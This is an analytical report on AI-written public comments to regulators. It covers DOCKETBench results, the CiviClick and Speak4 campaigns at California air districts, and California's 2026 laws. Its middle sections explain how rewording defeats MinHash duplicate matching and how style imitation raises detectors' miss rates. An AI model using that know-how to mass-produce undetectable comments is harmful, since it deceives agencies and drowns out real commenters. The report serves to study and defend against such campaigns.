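Nay worried more about the loss of human oversight, because automation makes lobbying cheaper and faster, which gives firms a reason to supervise it less. Nay asked, but did not answer, where to draw the line between human-driven and AI-driven influence and how Congress should amend the lobbying disclosure laws. Under the 1995 Act's time test, less supervision also makes registration less likely, so the two questions are connected. Nay also thought nonprofits and individuals might benefit by being able to afford work that only wealthy organizations could pay for before.

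### How model-written comments differ from human ones

In the most detailed comparison so far, from November 2026, Spangher and colleagues used part of their DOCKET collection to build a test called DOCKETBench, with 558 dockets and 43,371 distinct claims from real comments. They gave five models proposed rules and asked how the rules should change. A separate model then judged whether each claim in the answers matched one that a real commenter had made.

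Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched a human one, but 65 to 82 percent of their ways of framing an argument and features of style matched those of human commenters on the same docket.

Of the claims made by GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, 60 percent were about procedure, compared with 16 percent of human claims. Fewer than 1 percent drew on experience, compared with about 6 percent for humans. Models opposed a proposal outright in 5 percent of their claims, while humans did so in 30 percent. Most of the models agreed most often with government or industry commenters and least often with labor unions. Telling a model to write as a particular group changed its stance but hardly changed its arguments.

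Three-quarters of the labor claims in the comparison concerned safety, compared with 6 percent of the models' claims. A union member who asks a chatbot for a comment without giving it any facts may therefore get a polished letter that leaves out what the union cares about most. Better information helped more than better instructions. When the researchers gave GPT-5 relevant evidence from other dockets, the share of its claims that matched human ones rose from 18 to 25 percent.

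A professional campaign would routinely supply such information, so these results probably understate what it could produce. The models tested were also well behind the best ones available in late 2026. A claim that no human made can still be valuable, since an agency might need to answer an objection precisely because nobody else had raised it. DOCKETBench measures resemblance to past comments, some of which chatbots may have written, and does not measure influence on an agency.

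### Why rewording defeats duplicate matching

Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments with MinHash, a standard method for finding similar texts. It treats each text as a set of short, overlapping sequences, such as every run of three words. The similarity of two texts is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two combined. MinHash estimates this from compact numerical fingerprints of the texts, which makes it fast enough to use on millions of comments.

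If a supporter changes one word in the middle of a 200-word form letter, three of its 198 three-word sequences change. The two versions still share 195 of the 201 sequences that appear in either one, a similarity of 97 percent, so the tool groups them together.

"The rule would raise costs for small farms" and "Small farms would pay more under this regulation" make the same point but share no three-word sequence, so their similarity is zero. Replacing every third word in a long letter also reduces its similarity to the original to zero, because no three-word sequence survives. A model that writes each comment from scratch varies the wording without special instruction, and can also change the order of the arguments and the length of the text.

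AI-written comments can affect research as well as agencies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected comments on federal AI policy and removed mass campaigns by deleting exact and near-duplicate submissions. If a campaign had used a model to word every comment differently, its comments could have stayed in the collection as the views of separate people.

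Software that compares meaning can still group the two sentences about farms. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes grouping comments by the issues they raise, which would let an agency answer an argument once, however many ways a campaign words it. The article also proposes that agencies flag near-duplicates that a single entity has generated with AI. Identifying these is harder because similar meaning does not prove a common source, as the net neutrality comments showed.

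### How reliable are AI detectors?

A detector judges each text separately, so it doesn't need a second copy for comparison. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) measure two error rates: the share of human-written texts that a detector labels as AI (false positives) and the share of AI-written texts that it labels as human (false negatives). For a public docket, false positives are usually worse, because an agency might disregard a real person's comment.

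When Kreps and Kriner wrote about their experiment in 2023, they cited detectors that were close to 90 percent accurate. Two years later, Jabarian and Imas found that one commercial detector, Pangram, could keep false positives at or below 0.5 percent without losing accuracy. But open-source detectors wrongly flagged up to 78 percent of human text, according to BFI's research brief *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

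General-purpose models can now detect AI-written text as well as specialized tools can. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the latest version of Pangram each caught 97 percent of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 human-written English documents, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the near-perfect record on human text is consistent with other tests.

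Those documents averaged 751 words, but many public comments are much shorter. Tran and colleagues set aside 2,125 short comments from their collection, with a median length of 113 words. The commercial detectors that Jabarian and Imas tested were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, their business school. The Decoder reported that Pangram's error rates on short texts still generally stayed below 1 percent, while its competitors did worse. Agencies should be cautious about any detector's result on a two-sentence comment.

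AI-written text is also harder to detect when it imitates a real person's style. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words. For some of the AI passages, the group simply asked the model for a piece on a topic. For others, the model first read five passages by a particular author and then imitated that author's style.

| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text from a simple request missed | AI text imitating an author missed |
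|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | Under 1% | 18% |

The detectors missed 24 to 29 percent of imitations of scientific writing. That matters for rulemaking, where the most useful comments are often technical. Public dockets also contain millions of real comments that a campaign could use as samples, much as Weiss did in 2019. If the invented campaign's 20,000 comments were similar in length and the detectors did equally well on them, between 2,000 and 3,600 would go undetected. Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing tools or editing by hand.

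Small differences in false positive rates matter in a large docket. If 100,000 people write their own comments, a tool with a false positive rate of 0.01 percent will wrongly flag about 10 comments as AI-written, while a tool with a rate of 4 percent will flag about 4,000.

It is also unclear what a detector should count as AI-written. A person may write a comment and ask a chatbot to fix the grammar, or ask it for arguments and put them in her own words. In a smaller sample of texts where a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, the leading models that Desai and colleagues tested detected AI wording in only 77 to 81 percent. Some of these texts had been edited very lightly, so calling them human would be only a small mistake. When a person had written up a model's ideas, the same models identified the source of the ideas in 30 to 98 percent of cases. A rule about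 computer-generated comments depends on who supplied the substance, but most detectors assess only the wording.

*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) warns that false positive rates remain high under some definitions of AI-generated text, even for Pangram, and recommends building and testing detectors for a specific use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) gives an example. It ran detectors on application essays from before ChatGPT's release and found very few false positives. Counting "mixed" verdicts and accepting less confident ones raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold. An agency could run the same check on comments it received before late 2022. Measuring how much AI text a detector misses would be harder, because the agency does not know which of the comments it receives now were written by AI.

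Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to checking documents. Desai and colleagues put the price of checking 1,000 documents with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $27, so 20,000 documents of the same length would cost about $540. But the result would not identify the client, because the best models can usually identify which of the three largest American labs made the model that wrote a text, and thousands of unrelated people use each lab's models.

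Such screening could also threaten commenters' anonymity. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the account behind a single comment 69 percent of the time when the writer was a very active user of the discussion site Reddit. Models do much worse with people who have published little online, so most ordinary commenters face less risk. But a scientist or blogger who comments anonymously on her employer's industry might be easy to identify.

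### What readers do when they know

A message may be just as persuasive to an agency or legislator who learns that AI wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed policy messages to 1,601 Americans. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points. Labeling the messages as written by AI or by a human expert made no difference to how persuasive they were, even though most participants believed the labels.

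People react differently to personal messages. Zhu and Molnar showed more than 1,300 people messages such as an emailed apology, according to Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize*. Most readers did not suspect AI when nobody mentioned it, but readers judged the sender more harshly when they knew AI was used.

A letter from a constituent is partly an argument and partly a sign that a voter cared enough to write. An AI label might leave the argument as persuasive as before but make the letter weaker evidence of how strongly the voter feels. Neither experiment tested this on legislators or agency staff, who read such messages as part of their jobs and may be harder to persuade.

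## The California air district campaigns and other comment floods of 2025 and 2026

On June 6, 2025, Southern California's air pollution regulator voted 7 to 5 against charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees through CiviClick, a company that sells advocacy software. When agency staff checked with some of the supposed senders, three said they knew nothing about the emails. The public evidence doesn't show that all the emails were AI-written or fake, or that they decided the vote, although commentators have since made all three claims.

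Accounts of such campaigns often merge four claims: that AI wrote the messages, that the people named on them did not consent, that the organizers hid who was paying, and that the messages changed the decision. Each claim needs its own evidence. The table shows how well each is supported in the Southern California case and in a smaller one in the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Claim | South Coast, 2025 | Bay Area, 2025–2026 |
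|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the messages | Not established; CiviClick denies it | Not established; the organizer denies it |
| Named people did not consent | Three people say they knew nothing of the messages; total unknown | Ten people say so; the organizer disputes it |
| The payer was hidden | Yes, the client is still unnamed | Partly; the organizer is known, but not who funded the emails |
| The messages changed the decision | Plausible but unproven | No good evidence |

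### The South Coast rules and the campaign against them

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Los Angeles, Orange, Riverside and San Bernardino counties. Its staff spent nearly two years on Rules 1111 and 1121, which dealt with furnaces and water heaters. Gas models emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog. The rules would have set sales targets for electric heat pumps, starting at 30 percent of heater sales in 2027 and reaching 90 percent in 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance sold, as Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

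The fees started at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by GovTech. South Coast AQMD expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths and more than 10,000 new cases of asthma. The rules would not have banned gas heaters, and the district stressed in a notice about the revised proposal that homeowners could still choose gas. Some opponents continued to call the proposal a mandate.

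Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick to generate opposition. Two months after the vote, he and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, took credit for the result in *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview in Campaigns and Elections, a trade magazine for political consultants. Clevinger said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates and generated more than 20,000 messages.

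The emails came in two rounds. Klink said the district amended the rules partway through, and its staff then objected that people were commenting on the old version. CiviClick started again and produced three times as many emails as in the first round. If the total of 20,000 covers both rounds, the first brought in about 5,000 and the second about 15,000. Some people may have written twice, so there may be fewer senders than emails.

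Klink also said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results and met its targets early. The marketing companies in the 2017 net neutrality case had promised to find supporters, and most of them made the supporters up. A guarantee gives a vendor a motive to fabricate supporters, but it is not evidence that CiviClick did.

### Did AI write the South Coast emails?

CiviClick calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", and its advertised features include an automatic message generator and "auto-randomizing" messages, according to Futurism. The advertising doesn't show what the software did for Klink. The Los Angeles Times said it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, although the headline of the republished article calls the comments AI-generated.

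Clevinger later told the newspaper and Takemura that CiviClick had not used AI tools in this campaign, but confirmed that it offers clients AI to personalize messages. The company also denies sending messages without people's consent. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura he was "highly skeptical" of the denial about AI and wanted investigators to test it.

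In the sponsored interview, Clevinger contrasted CiviClick's "personalized 1-to-1 messages" with the form letters that most platforms send. A language model could produce such variety, but so could people editing a draft or a program that swaps phrases, like the one used in 2017. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. That suggests nobody read the email carefully before it went out, but either a person or a model could easily have put the wrong name in a template.

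The district found the emails' language patterns and metadata suspect but did not conclude that AI had generated the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Running a good AI detector on all 20,000 emails would be a cheap way to test CiviClick's denial, if the emails were long enough for it to work.

### What five replies can show

The district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails and asked whether they had sent them or authorized someone else to. Of the five who answered, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they had no knowledge of one.

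Five answers are too few to conclude that 60 percent of the emails, or 12,000, were fake. Even if the five people had been a random sample of all senders, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 15 to 95 percent. But the sample was not random, because they chose to answer. Someone who learns that a stranger has used her name may be more likely to reply than someone who remembers sending the email, or she may take the agency's message for a scam and delete it.

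Between 3 and 170 of the 172 people contacted had no knowledge of their emails, and the check cannot narrow that range without assumptions about those who did not answer. It is even less informative about the full 20,000, because the published accounts do not explain how staff chose whom to contact. The district itself said it had too few responses to draw a definitive conclusion.

Three people denied knowledge of messages sent in their names. That is enough to justify a proper investigation, and it is good evidence that something went wrong unless all three had forgotten. Two others confirmed their messages, so at least some of the emails were genuine.

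If staff had drawn 172 names at random and all of them had answered, the district could have estimated the share of false attributions to within about 8 percentage points, so the number of people contacted was not the main problem. The district would have learned far more by phoning people or visiting a few dozen addresses than by writing to thousands more who might not reply. CiviClick could also help by giving an independent auditor its records of who agreed to what, and when.

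Staff also noticed that several emails came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Advocacy platforms often send messages from their own servers, so a shared address is consistent with honest use. But unlike a message from the named person's own account, it gives the agency no independent sign that the person was involved.

### Who paid for the emails

The public still does not know who paid for the campaign. Klink did not answer the Los Angeles Times's questions about who funded it or what it cost. Clevinger referred to Klink's "client" and praised Klink for raising the money, so it is unclear whether one organization paid or several.

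Suspicion has centered on the gas industry. Klink is a partner at California Strategies, a large lobbying firm with more than 100 clients, including Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas. Southern California Gas openly opposed the rules. But Klink also runs a separate firm, Klink Campaigns, and California Strategies has other clients who might have disliked the fees, such as the California Apartment Association. Klink's link to Sempra does not show that the company paid for the campaign, though it is a good reason to ask.

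Reporters found California Strategies' client list in lobbying data the firm had filed with the state, but the data did not show who had paid for these emails. To learn that, a board member who received 20,000 messages about water heaters would have needed a much more specific disclosure, ideally before the vote.

### Did the emails change the vote?

Klink said that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference". Clevinger said they had won by one vote, presumably because one member changing sides would have produced a 6–6 tie. Both were promoting their services in a sponsored article, so they had reason to exaggerate. The Los Angeles Times, a more independent source, lent the claim some support by reporting that agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. An agenda item usually attracts only a handful of comments, so 20,000 emails would have been hard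 to ignore.

The board also faced pressure from many other sources. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. Southern California Gas and its allies had urged mayors and other officials to write letters, testify and pass resolutions. Bill Essayli, the U.S. Attorney for the region, had warned the board that his office would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online, and many speakers worried about housing costs, according to LAist's *Southern California air quality regulators reject plan to phase out gas*.

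A majority of the board cited the cost to homeowners and a lack of electrical infrastructure, according to *Southern California Regulators Reject Plan to Phase Out Gas-Powered Furnaces* (McLaughlin, 2025). Klink's campaign had also emphasized cost, so the emails may have reinforced an argument that members were already hearing from mayors and real estate groups. Separating the emails' influence from that of the mayors and real estate groups would require interviews with the seven members who voted no, or their internal messages. The board sent the proposals back to a committee rather than abandoning them, but by March 2026 it had set no date to reconsider them.

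The volume of comments probably matters more to a board like this than to a federal agency, because many of its members also hold local elected office. They see an email from a resident partly as a message from a voter, and 20,000 such emails look like a political risk even if they all make the same point. A false name therefore does more damage here than in a federal docket, where officials mainly look for new evidence.

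An opinion piece in the Star-Telegram describes lobbyists using AI to simulate opposition and secretly using real people's identities to deceive regulators. These are separate claims that are easily conflated. Three people's denials lend some support to the claim about identities, but they are not evidence that AI was used.

### Disclosure law at the air district

None of the three federal regimes covered the South Coast emails, because the emails went to a regional board and there is no sign of a foreign client. Similarly, if the trade group in the invented campaign had been fighting a regional rule instead of a federal one, its software firm could have emailed every member of the air board without those emails counting toward a federal registration requirement.

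Since 2019, California law has required some automated online accounts to disclose that they are bots, but the law fits this case poorly. Its political provision covers attempts to influence votes in an election, not a board's vote on a rule. An email that a platform sends at a resident's request may not count as a bot's message either. If CiviClick's denial is true, there may also have been no bot involved.

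The false names could fall under a California law that makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online knowingly and without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. Prosecutors would have to prove that a particular person knew the named residents had not agreed. A careless vendor that bought bad data might escape prosecution, much as the broadband companies escaped penalties in New York.

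In the months after the Los Angeles Times investigation, California legislators took up bills on AI participation and faked public support. None of these bills, which the next section covers, was law when the emails arrived.

### The Bay Area emails

The Bay Area Air District regulates air pollution in nine counties around San Francisco. Between November 12 and December 19, 2025, its board chair, Lynda Hopkins, received at least 85 emails, apparently from residents, urging the board to study the social and economic effects of each new regulation before adopting it. The district already does such studies, as state law requires, and its staff were drafting a policy to formalize the practice. Critics worried that a broader requirement would discourage strict pollution rules.

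The emails came through Speak4, a platform that advertises "AI-powered custom letters". The Bay Area Council, a business group, had hired Speak4 for a campaign under the name Common Sense Coalition. A watchdog organization obtained the emails through a public records request and shared them with the San Francisco Chronicle. Caltrain's *Correspondence as of March 13, 2026* (2026) reproduces the Chronicle's article of March 12, 2026.

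Ten people told the Chronicle that they had not sent or authorized the emails under their names. Anthony Clewis, a Navy veteran in San Pablo, said of the letter dated November 25, "This was forged." Eric Jordan, a behavioral health case manager in Emeryville, compared it to forging a check. A third man said he rarely wrote such emails because he didn't think they made a difference.

Rufus Jeffris, the Council's spokesperson, denied that the Council or Speak4 had submitted letters on anyone's behalf. Jeffris said a letter could go out only after a person entered their first and last name, email address and ZIP code on the campaign's website and hit "Send". Speak4 did not respond to the newspaper.

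Both accounts could be true. The process Jeffris described shows that someone filled in the form, but not that it was the person named. Anyone with a list of residents' details could have entered them by hand or with a program. A confirmation link sent to each email address would have caught most such cases, but Jeffris did not mention one. Some of the ten may also have forgotten signing, though several said they had never heard of the campaign. Speak4's records of when and from where each form arrived would help settle the question.

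The evidence that AI was used is weaker still. All 85 emails followed one of five templates, and each template appeared between 8 and 29 times. Ordinary form-letter campaigns work this way, and people could edit the text before sending it. Jeffris said that Speak4 did not use AI in the campaign. AI could have drafted the templates, but one person could also have written them in an afternoon.

Later accounts have gone further than the Chronicle. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, wrote that a software company had sent at least 85 letters that concerned locals had not written and sent. The Chronicle had established that ten people denied sending theirs, but had not shown this for the other 75.

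### Chevron's payment and the Bay Area decision

The Bay Area Council ran the campaign openly, unlike Klink's client, whose identity was secret. But the Council's members include Chevron and other oil companies, and it was unclear who had asked it to take up the issue.

Green found lobbying disclosures showing that Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, when the Council was campaigning against the district's rules on gas appliances. The Council did not answer questions about what the money was for, and Chevron did not comment.

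The filing does not show that Chevron paid for the emails, because the second quarter began in April, more than three months after the last of the 85 emails and several weeks after the Chronicle exposed them. The money may have supported the Council's later campaign. The filing is still useful because it names a donor and a sum, but a disclosure that also named the campaign would have answered Green's question.

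The emails' influence on the district is also doubtful. In spring 2026, district staff recommended a one-year delay to a rule that would gradually replace gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes, and the Council claimed a victory. The Sierra Club also claimed a victory after the board's November 4 decision, which kept the rule, set a new starting date of January 2028 and allowed flexibility for poorer households and difficult installations, according to the club's *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026).

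The Council wanted the delay, but the emails the Chronicle examined asked for economic studies of future rules in general. Eighty-five form letters were also a small part of the pressure on the board. The Sierra Club alone counted 9,394 petition signatures, 1,262 personalized messages and 10,000 phone calls on the other side. Its supporters' messages were also part of an organized campaign. An organized campaign on either side is legitimate if the people named in it have agreed to take part.

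### How the two districts plan to check commenters

Both districts accepted comments by email. Greg Nudd, a senior official at the Bay Area district, told the Chronicle that the district would replace email with a website where people must submit their own comments. The South Coast district is considering a secure portal and some form of human verification.

These changes could stop a platform from sending thousands of messages from its own address. They would also make honest campaigns harder to run, because supporters would have to visit the agency's site instead of clicking once on an advocacy group's page. Plummer told Planning Magazine that fake comments make real ones less credible, but that new safeguards might discourage people from commenting.

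Kelly Hickler, a planner who has written guidance on public engagement, suggested light checks such as asking for a ZIP code, because people may not want to share more personal data. But the Speak4 form already asked for a ZIP code, and this did not prevent the disputed emails. Contact lists usually include ZIP codes. Confirming that a person controls the email address is a better test, though someone who creates fake accounts in other people's names could still pass it.

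Neither portal would necessarily reveal the client. A resident who agrees to send a letter would pass every identity check, even if a company paid a consultant to find her and write the letter. The districts would need to ask separately who organized and funded the campaign.

### The calls for an investigation

In February 2026, environmental and health advocates asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta and Los Angeles District Attorney Nathan Hochman to investigate the CiviClick campaign, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). On March 12, a second group asked Bonta and the district attorneys of San Francisco, Alameda and Santa Clara counties to investigate the Speak4 emails, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026).

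Later that month, 22 state and local elected officials wrote to Bonta and the four district attorneys to support an investigation of both campaigns. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) says it remained unknown who had funded the campaigns, whose identities they had used without consent and whether anyone had broken California law. The press release's subheading refers to "more than 20,000 AI-generated comments", which assumes a fact that an investigation would have to establish.

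Takemura reported that prosecutors had not opened a formal investigation by mid-March, and none is known to have announced one since. There are no known charges, lawsuits by prosecutors or settlements over either campaign. This does not clear the companies, because prosecutors often investigate without saying so, and New York took about four years to reach its first settlements over the 2017 comments.

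Prosecutors have tools that the air districts lack. A subpoena could obtain CiviClick's and Speak4's consent records, the internet addresses behind each submission, and the contracts and invoices that name the clients. California also has a precedent, since the San Diego District Attorney's office shared in one of the net neutrality settlements. But server logs and consent records may not last for years, so the most useful evidence could disappear if prosecutors delay.

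### Disputes in other forums

CiviClick faced a similar complaint in North Carolina, where it sent emails to county commissioners in 2025 supporting a gas pipeline. Two commissioners replied to people they took to be constituents. Those people said they hadn't sent the messages and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about, according to E&E News reporting that Takemura describes. This evidence is useful because it came from commissioners answering their mail rather than from a survey. But two cases cannot show how common the problem was, and these two do not show whether AI wrote the emails or whether the emails affected any decision. Federal lobbying law did not apply because the recipients were county officials.

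By contrast, a British service described by Planning Magazine uses AI to help a person object to housing projects and automatically sends the objection to every project under review. AI's role is large and open, and the named person has chosen to take part. A rule against false attribution would not affect the service, but planning officials could still receive far more objections than they can usefully read.

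In March 2026, a dispute arose over about 37,000 entries opposing a tax bill in Washington State. The state legislature lets people record online whether they support or oppose a bill, without writing testimony. Each entry needs only a name and a position, so a simple script could submit thousands of them, and an AI detector might have no text to examine. The important question is whether the people named had agreed to the entries. Washington's lobbying law covers paid grassroots campaigns, so an organizer who spent enough on recruiting signers might have had to report it. The number of disputed entries does not show that anyone spent that much, or that the entries affected the bill.

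In Ohio, the disputed comments concerned energy projects. The state's Power Siting Board, which approves large ones, has rejected solar farms partly because of local opposition, so false names could matter more there than in a proceeding decided on technical evidence. But a disputed name only raises the question of whether that person consented to the comment. Investigators would need separate evidence to show that AI was involved, that someone concealed a payment or that the comments influenced the board. Federal lobbying law does not cover comments to a state board.

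In September 2026, a group was accused of using AI to generate support for the Paramount merger. Even if it did, real supporters may have approved the messages, and the group may have been open about its funding. Federal lobbying law may have applied, depending on who received the messages and whether the group was acting for a paying client, but it would not have required the group to disclose its use of AI.

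## California's 2026 laws on AI participation and faked public support

California enacted two laws in 2026 that are relevant to campaigns like those aimed at the air districts. Under SB 1159, an AI system is not a person with a right to comment at public meetings, respond to proposed regulations or request government records. AB 1736 forbids organizations that employ lobbyists or hire lobbying firms to fake public support. Neither law requires anyone to disclose that AI wrote a message or who paid for it. Neither has an urgency clause, so both should take effect on January 1, 2027.

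### What SB 1159 changes

Senator Christopher Cabaldon wrote SB 1159, and the governor signed it on September 30, 2026, as chapter 863 of that year's statutes. Nobody voted against it on the floor of either house. The final text, which the legislative tracking service GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces, covers seven state laws:

- the Public Records Act and the Legislative Open Records Act, which let people obtain government documents;
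- the Bagley-Keene Open Meeting Act and the Ralph M. Brown Act, which open the meetings of state and local bodies to the public;
- the state's own Administrative Procedure Act, which governs regulations and hearings;
- the California Environmental Quality Act and the Coastal Act, which give the public a say on development.

In these laws, "person" and similar terms, such as "member of the public", will exclude "artificial intelligence systems, autonomous agents, or robots, whether physical or digital". If an AI agent acting on nobody's behalf asks a city for documents, the city will not have to give it the response that the Public Records Act requires within ten days. If a computer-generated witness appears by video at a council meeting, the clerk will not have to let it speak.

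The bill may have little practical effect. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), notes that no agency currently treats AI as a person, so "it is not entirely clear what effect this bill will have". At a March hearing, Senator Roger Niello asked how the bill would have stopped the comment floods and who would enforce it. Cabaldon replied that there was "nothing to enforce in the bill", according to a transcript from the news outlet CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026). The new definitions relieve agencies of a duty to AI systems but put no duty on the people who run them.

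### How much participation is ordinary?

Almost every AI agent that writes to a government acts for a person or company. SB 1159's own-use clause allows a natural person (a human being, not a company) to use AI, autonomous agents or assistive technology for her own engagement with an agency, as long as the volume and frequency of that engagement are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

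The law sets no number and does not say who decides. In practice, the agency will decide first, and a court may review its decision if someone sues. Cabaldon told an Assembly committee in June that the burden would be on the agency and that a city attorney would want to be "airtight sure" that a message came from AI, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

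Cabaldon's testimony was more permissive than the bill's text. Assemblymember Carl DeMaio asked whether AI could still write a very cumbersome records request if an individual consented to sending it. Cabaldon said yes, and that with consent the request was "no longer subject to the language of the bill". But the own-use clause limits volume even with consent. If a reporter had an AI agent send one request to each of several hundred cities in a day, few people would call that ordinary participation, even though she consented to every request. Each city would receive only one, however, and the law does not specify whether to count requests per agency or in total.

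It is also unclear what happens when someone exceeds the limit. The clause says the section "does not prohibit" ordinary use of AI, but the section contains only a definition and prohibits nothing. An agency could argue that the excess requests come from the AI system and that the agency may therefore ignore them. The reporter could reply that she is a person and made every request. Her argument would be strong for requests she had chosen and read, but weaker for requests an agent came up with each morning without her review.

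Because the clause applies to each person's actions separately, it does not limit a large campaign whose participants have all agreed to take part. Cabaldon said that a supporter could type three words into an advocacy group's form, let AI write the rest of the letter and press send. If 20,000 people did this, each would have participated once. Cabaldon's example of the problem was a city of under 10,000 people that receives tens of thousands of comments two days before a meeting, but SB 1159 does not help that city if the commenters are real.

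### AI-written comments from companies

The own-use clause protects only natural persons, but companies are still "persons." Several of the seven laws list corporations in their definitions, and under the findings in SB 1159, the terms cover "legally recognized entities" as well as human beings. So a manufacturer that files a chatbot-written comment in its own name is still a person commenting. The law excludes the AI system, not the text that a person or company produces with it. An agency would therefore go too far if it argued that the legislature deliberately left companies out of the own-use clause and that it can disregard what they write with AI.

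The omission oddly leaves companies outside the volume limit, which on its face is a condition only on what natural persons may do. A resident whose agent files 100 records requests a day has probably exceeded ordinary participation, but a company whose agent does the same can argue that it is a person, that it made the requests and that no limit applies. The city would then have to rely on its existing power to ask for narrower requests.

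The new definition for the Public Records Act also has a drafting problem. It excludes "other nonhuman entities", even though the same section defines "person" to include corporations. The bill's other six sets of definitions no longer contain that phrase. Read literally, the definition would stop a newspaper company from requesting records. A court would almost certainly reject that reading, but an agency that wanted to delay a request could try it.

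### Section 8319 and its missing penalty

SB 1159 also adds section 8319 to the Government Code, which bars anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely claim that a natural person appeared before a government agency, sent it information or otherwise engaged with it. The ban is not tied to the seven laws, and its wording is broad enough to cover a letter to a city council or a regional air board. It applies to both invented people and real people who never agreed.

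Section 8319 sets no fine or jail term, gives victims no express right to sue and names no agency to enforce it. The bill's official digest also lacks the "local program" label, which the legislature's lawyers use when a bill creates or widens a crime. AB 1736, which widens a crime, has that label. Prosecutors could try to treat a breach of section 8319 as an unlawful practice under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets them seek civil penalties from businesses. New York used its general business laws in a similar way over the fake net neutrality comments, though such laws are hard to apply when the person faking comments is not selling a service.

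Another obstacle is that a prosecutor has to prove AI was part of the deception, and the organizers of both air district campaigns deny using it. The section would not cover a firm that used ordinary mailing software to paste residents' names into a few templates, though the residents would be just as wronged. A firm that did use AI could argue that the model only wrote the text and that a simple script attached the names. The better reading is that the section covers the whole operation, but no court has yet ruled on this.

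### A verification tool that does not read text

Under SB 1159, agencies may use a "disclosure verification tool" to find out whether AI is present. The phrase comes from the California AI Transparency Act, which makes developers of generative AI offer the public a free checking tool. The governor signed SB 1000, which revises that act, on the same day as SB 1159. Under the revised text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, the tool must assess "image, video, or audio content" that the developer's own system created or altered, but it need not assess text. An early draft of the 2024 act covered text, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, but the legislature removed it.

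A clerk could use such a tool to check a recording of a suspicious video witness, if she tried the right developer's tool, but it would not help her check 20,000 emails. Cabaldon acknowledged in March that text was harder to check than video. SB 1159 does not stop an agency from using a commercial text detector, but even a perfect one would not settle whether a resident agreed to send a letter, which is the legal question, because she may lawfully have AI write it.

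### Objections and amendments

Oakland Privacy, a privacy and civil rights coalition, and the First Amendment Coalition, which defends free speech and access to government, opposed SB 1159, arguing that it gave officials no clear test for deciding which comments and requests came from people. To decide accurately, officials would have to question people about themselves, but the Brown Act lets the public comment anonymously or under an alias. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could avoid a records request by declaring the requester an AI. It also warned that the bill could deter reporters and researchers who use AI to send requests to many agencies.

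Both groups thought existing tools were enough. Agencies can already ask people to narrow requests that are too broad or burdensome, and city clerks have long dealt with residents who want to speak on every item. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159* (2026) quotes Oakland Privacy, which wrote that Californians should not have to fear a new official answer to unwelcome speech: "you're not human, you're an AI".

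Cities, counties, special districts, municipal clerks and the Sierra Club supported the bill. Michael Silva, the vice mayor of Vacaville, described a clerk who has ten days to answer an AI-generated records request while a local journalist's request waits. The Senate privacy committee argued in its analysis that a motivated person might file dozens of requests a year, while an AI agent could file thousands in an afternoon. This is a good answer to the claim that existing tools suffice, since asking a requester to narrow one request does little good if software sends a new one every day.

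Supporters weakened their case by overstating what had happened at the South Coast air district. Cabaldon told the Assembly committee that an AI system had generated about 20,000 comments, but nobody has established this. A coalition of local governments wrote that "many" people had denied knowledge of their messages, but the district had heard this from three people.

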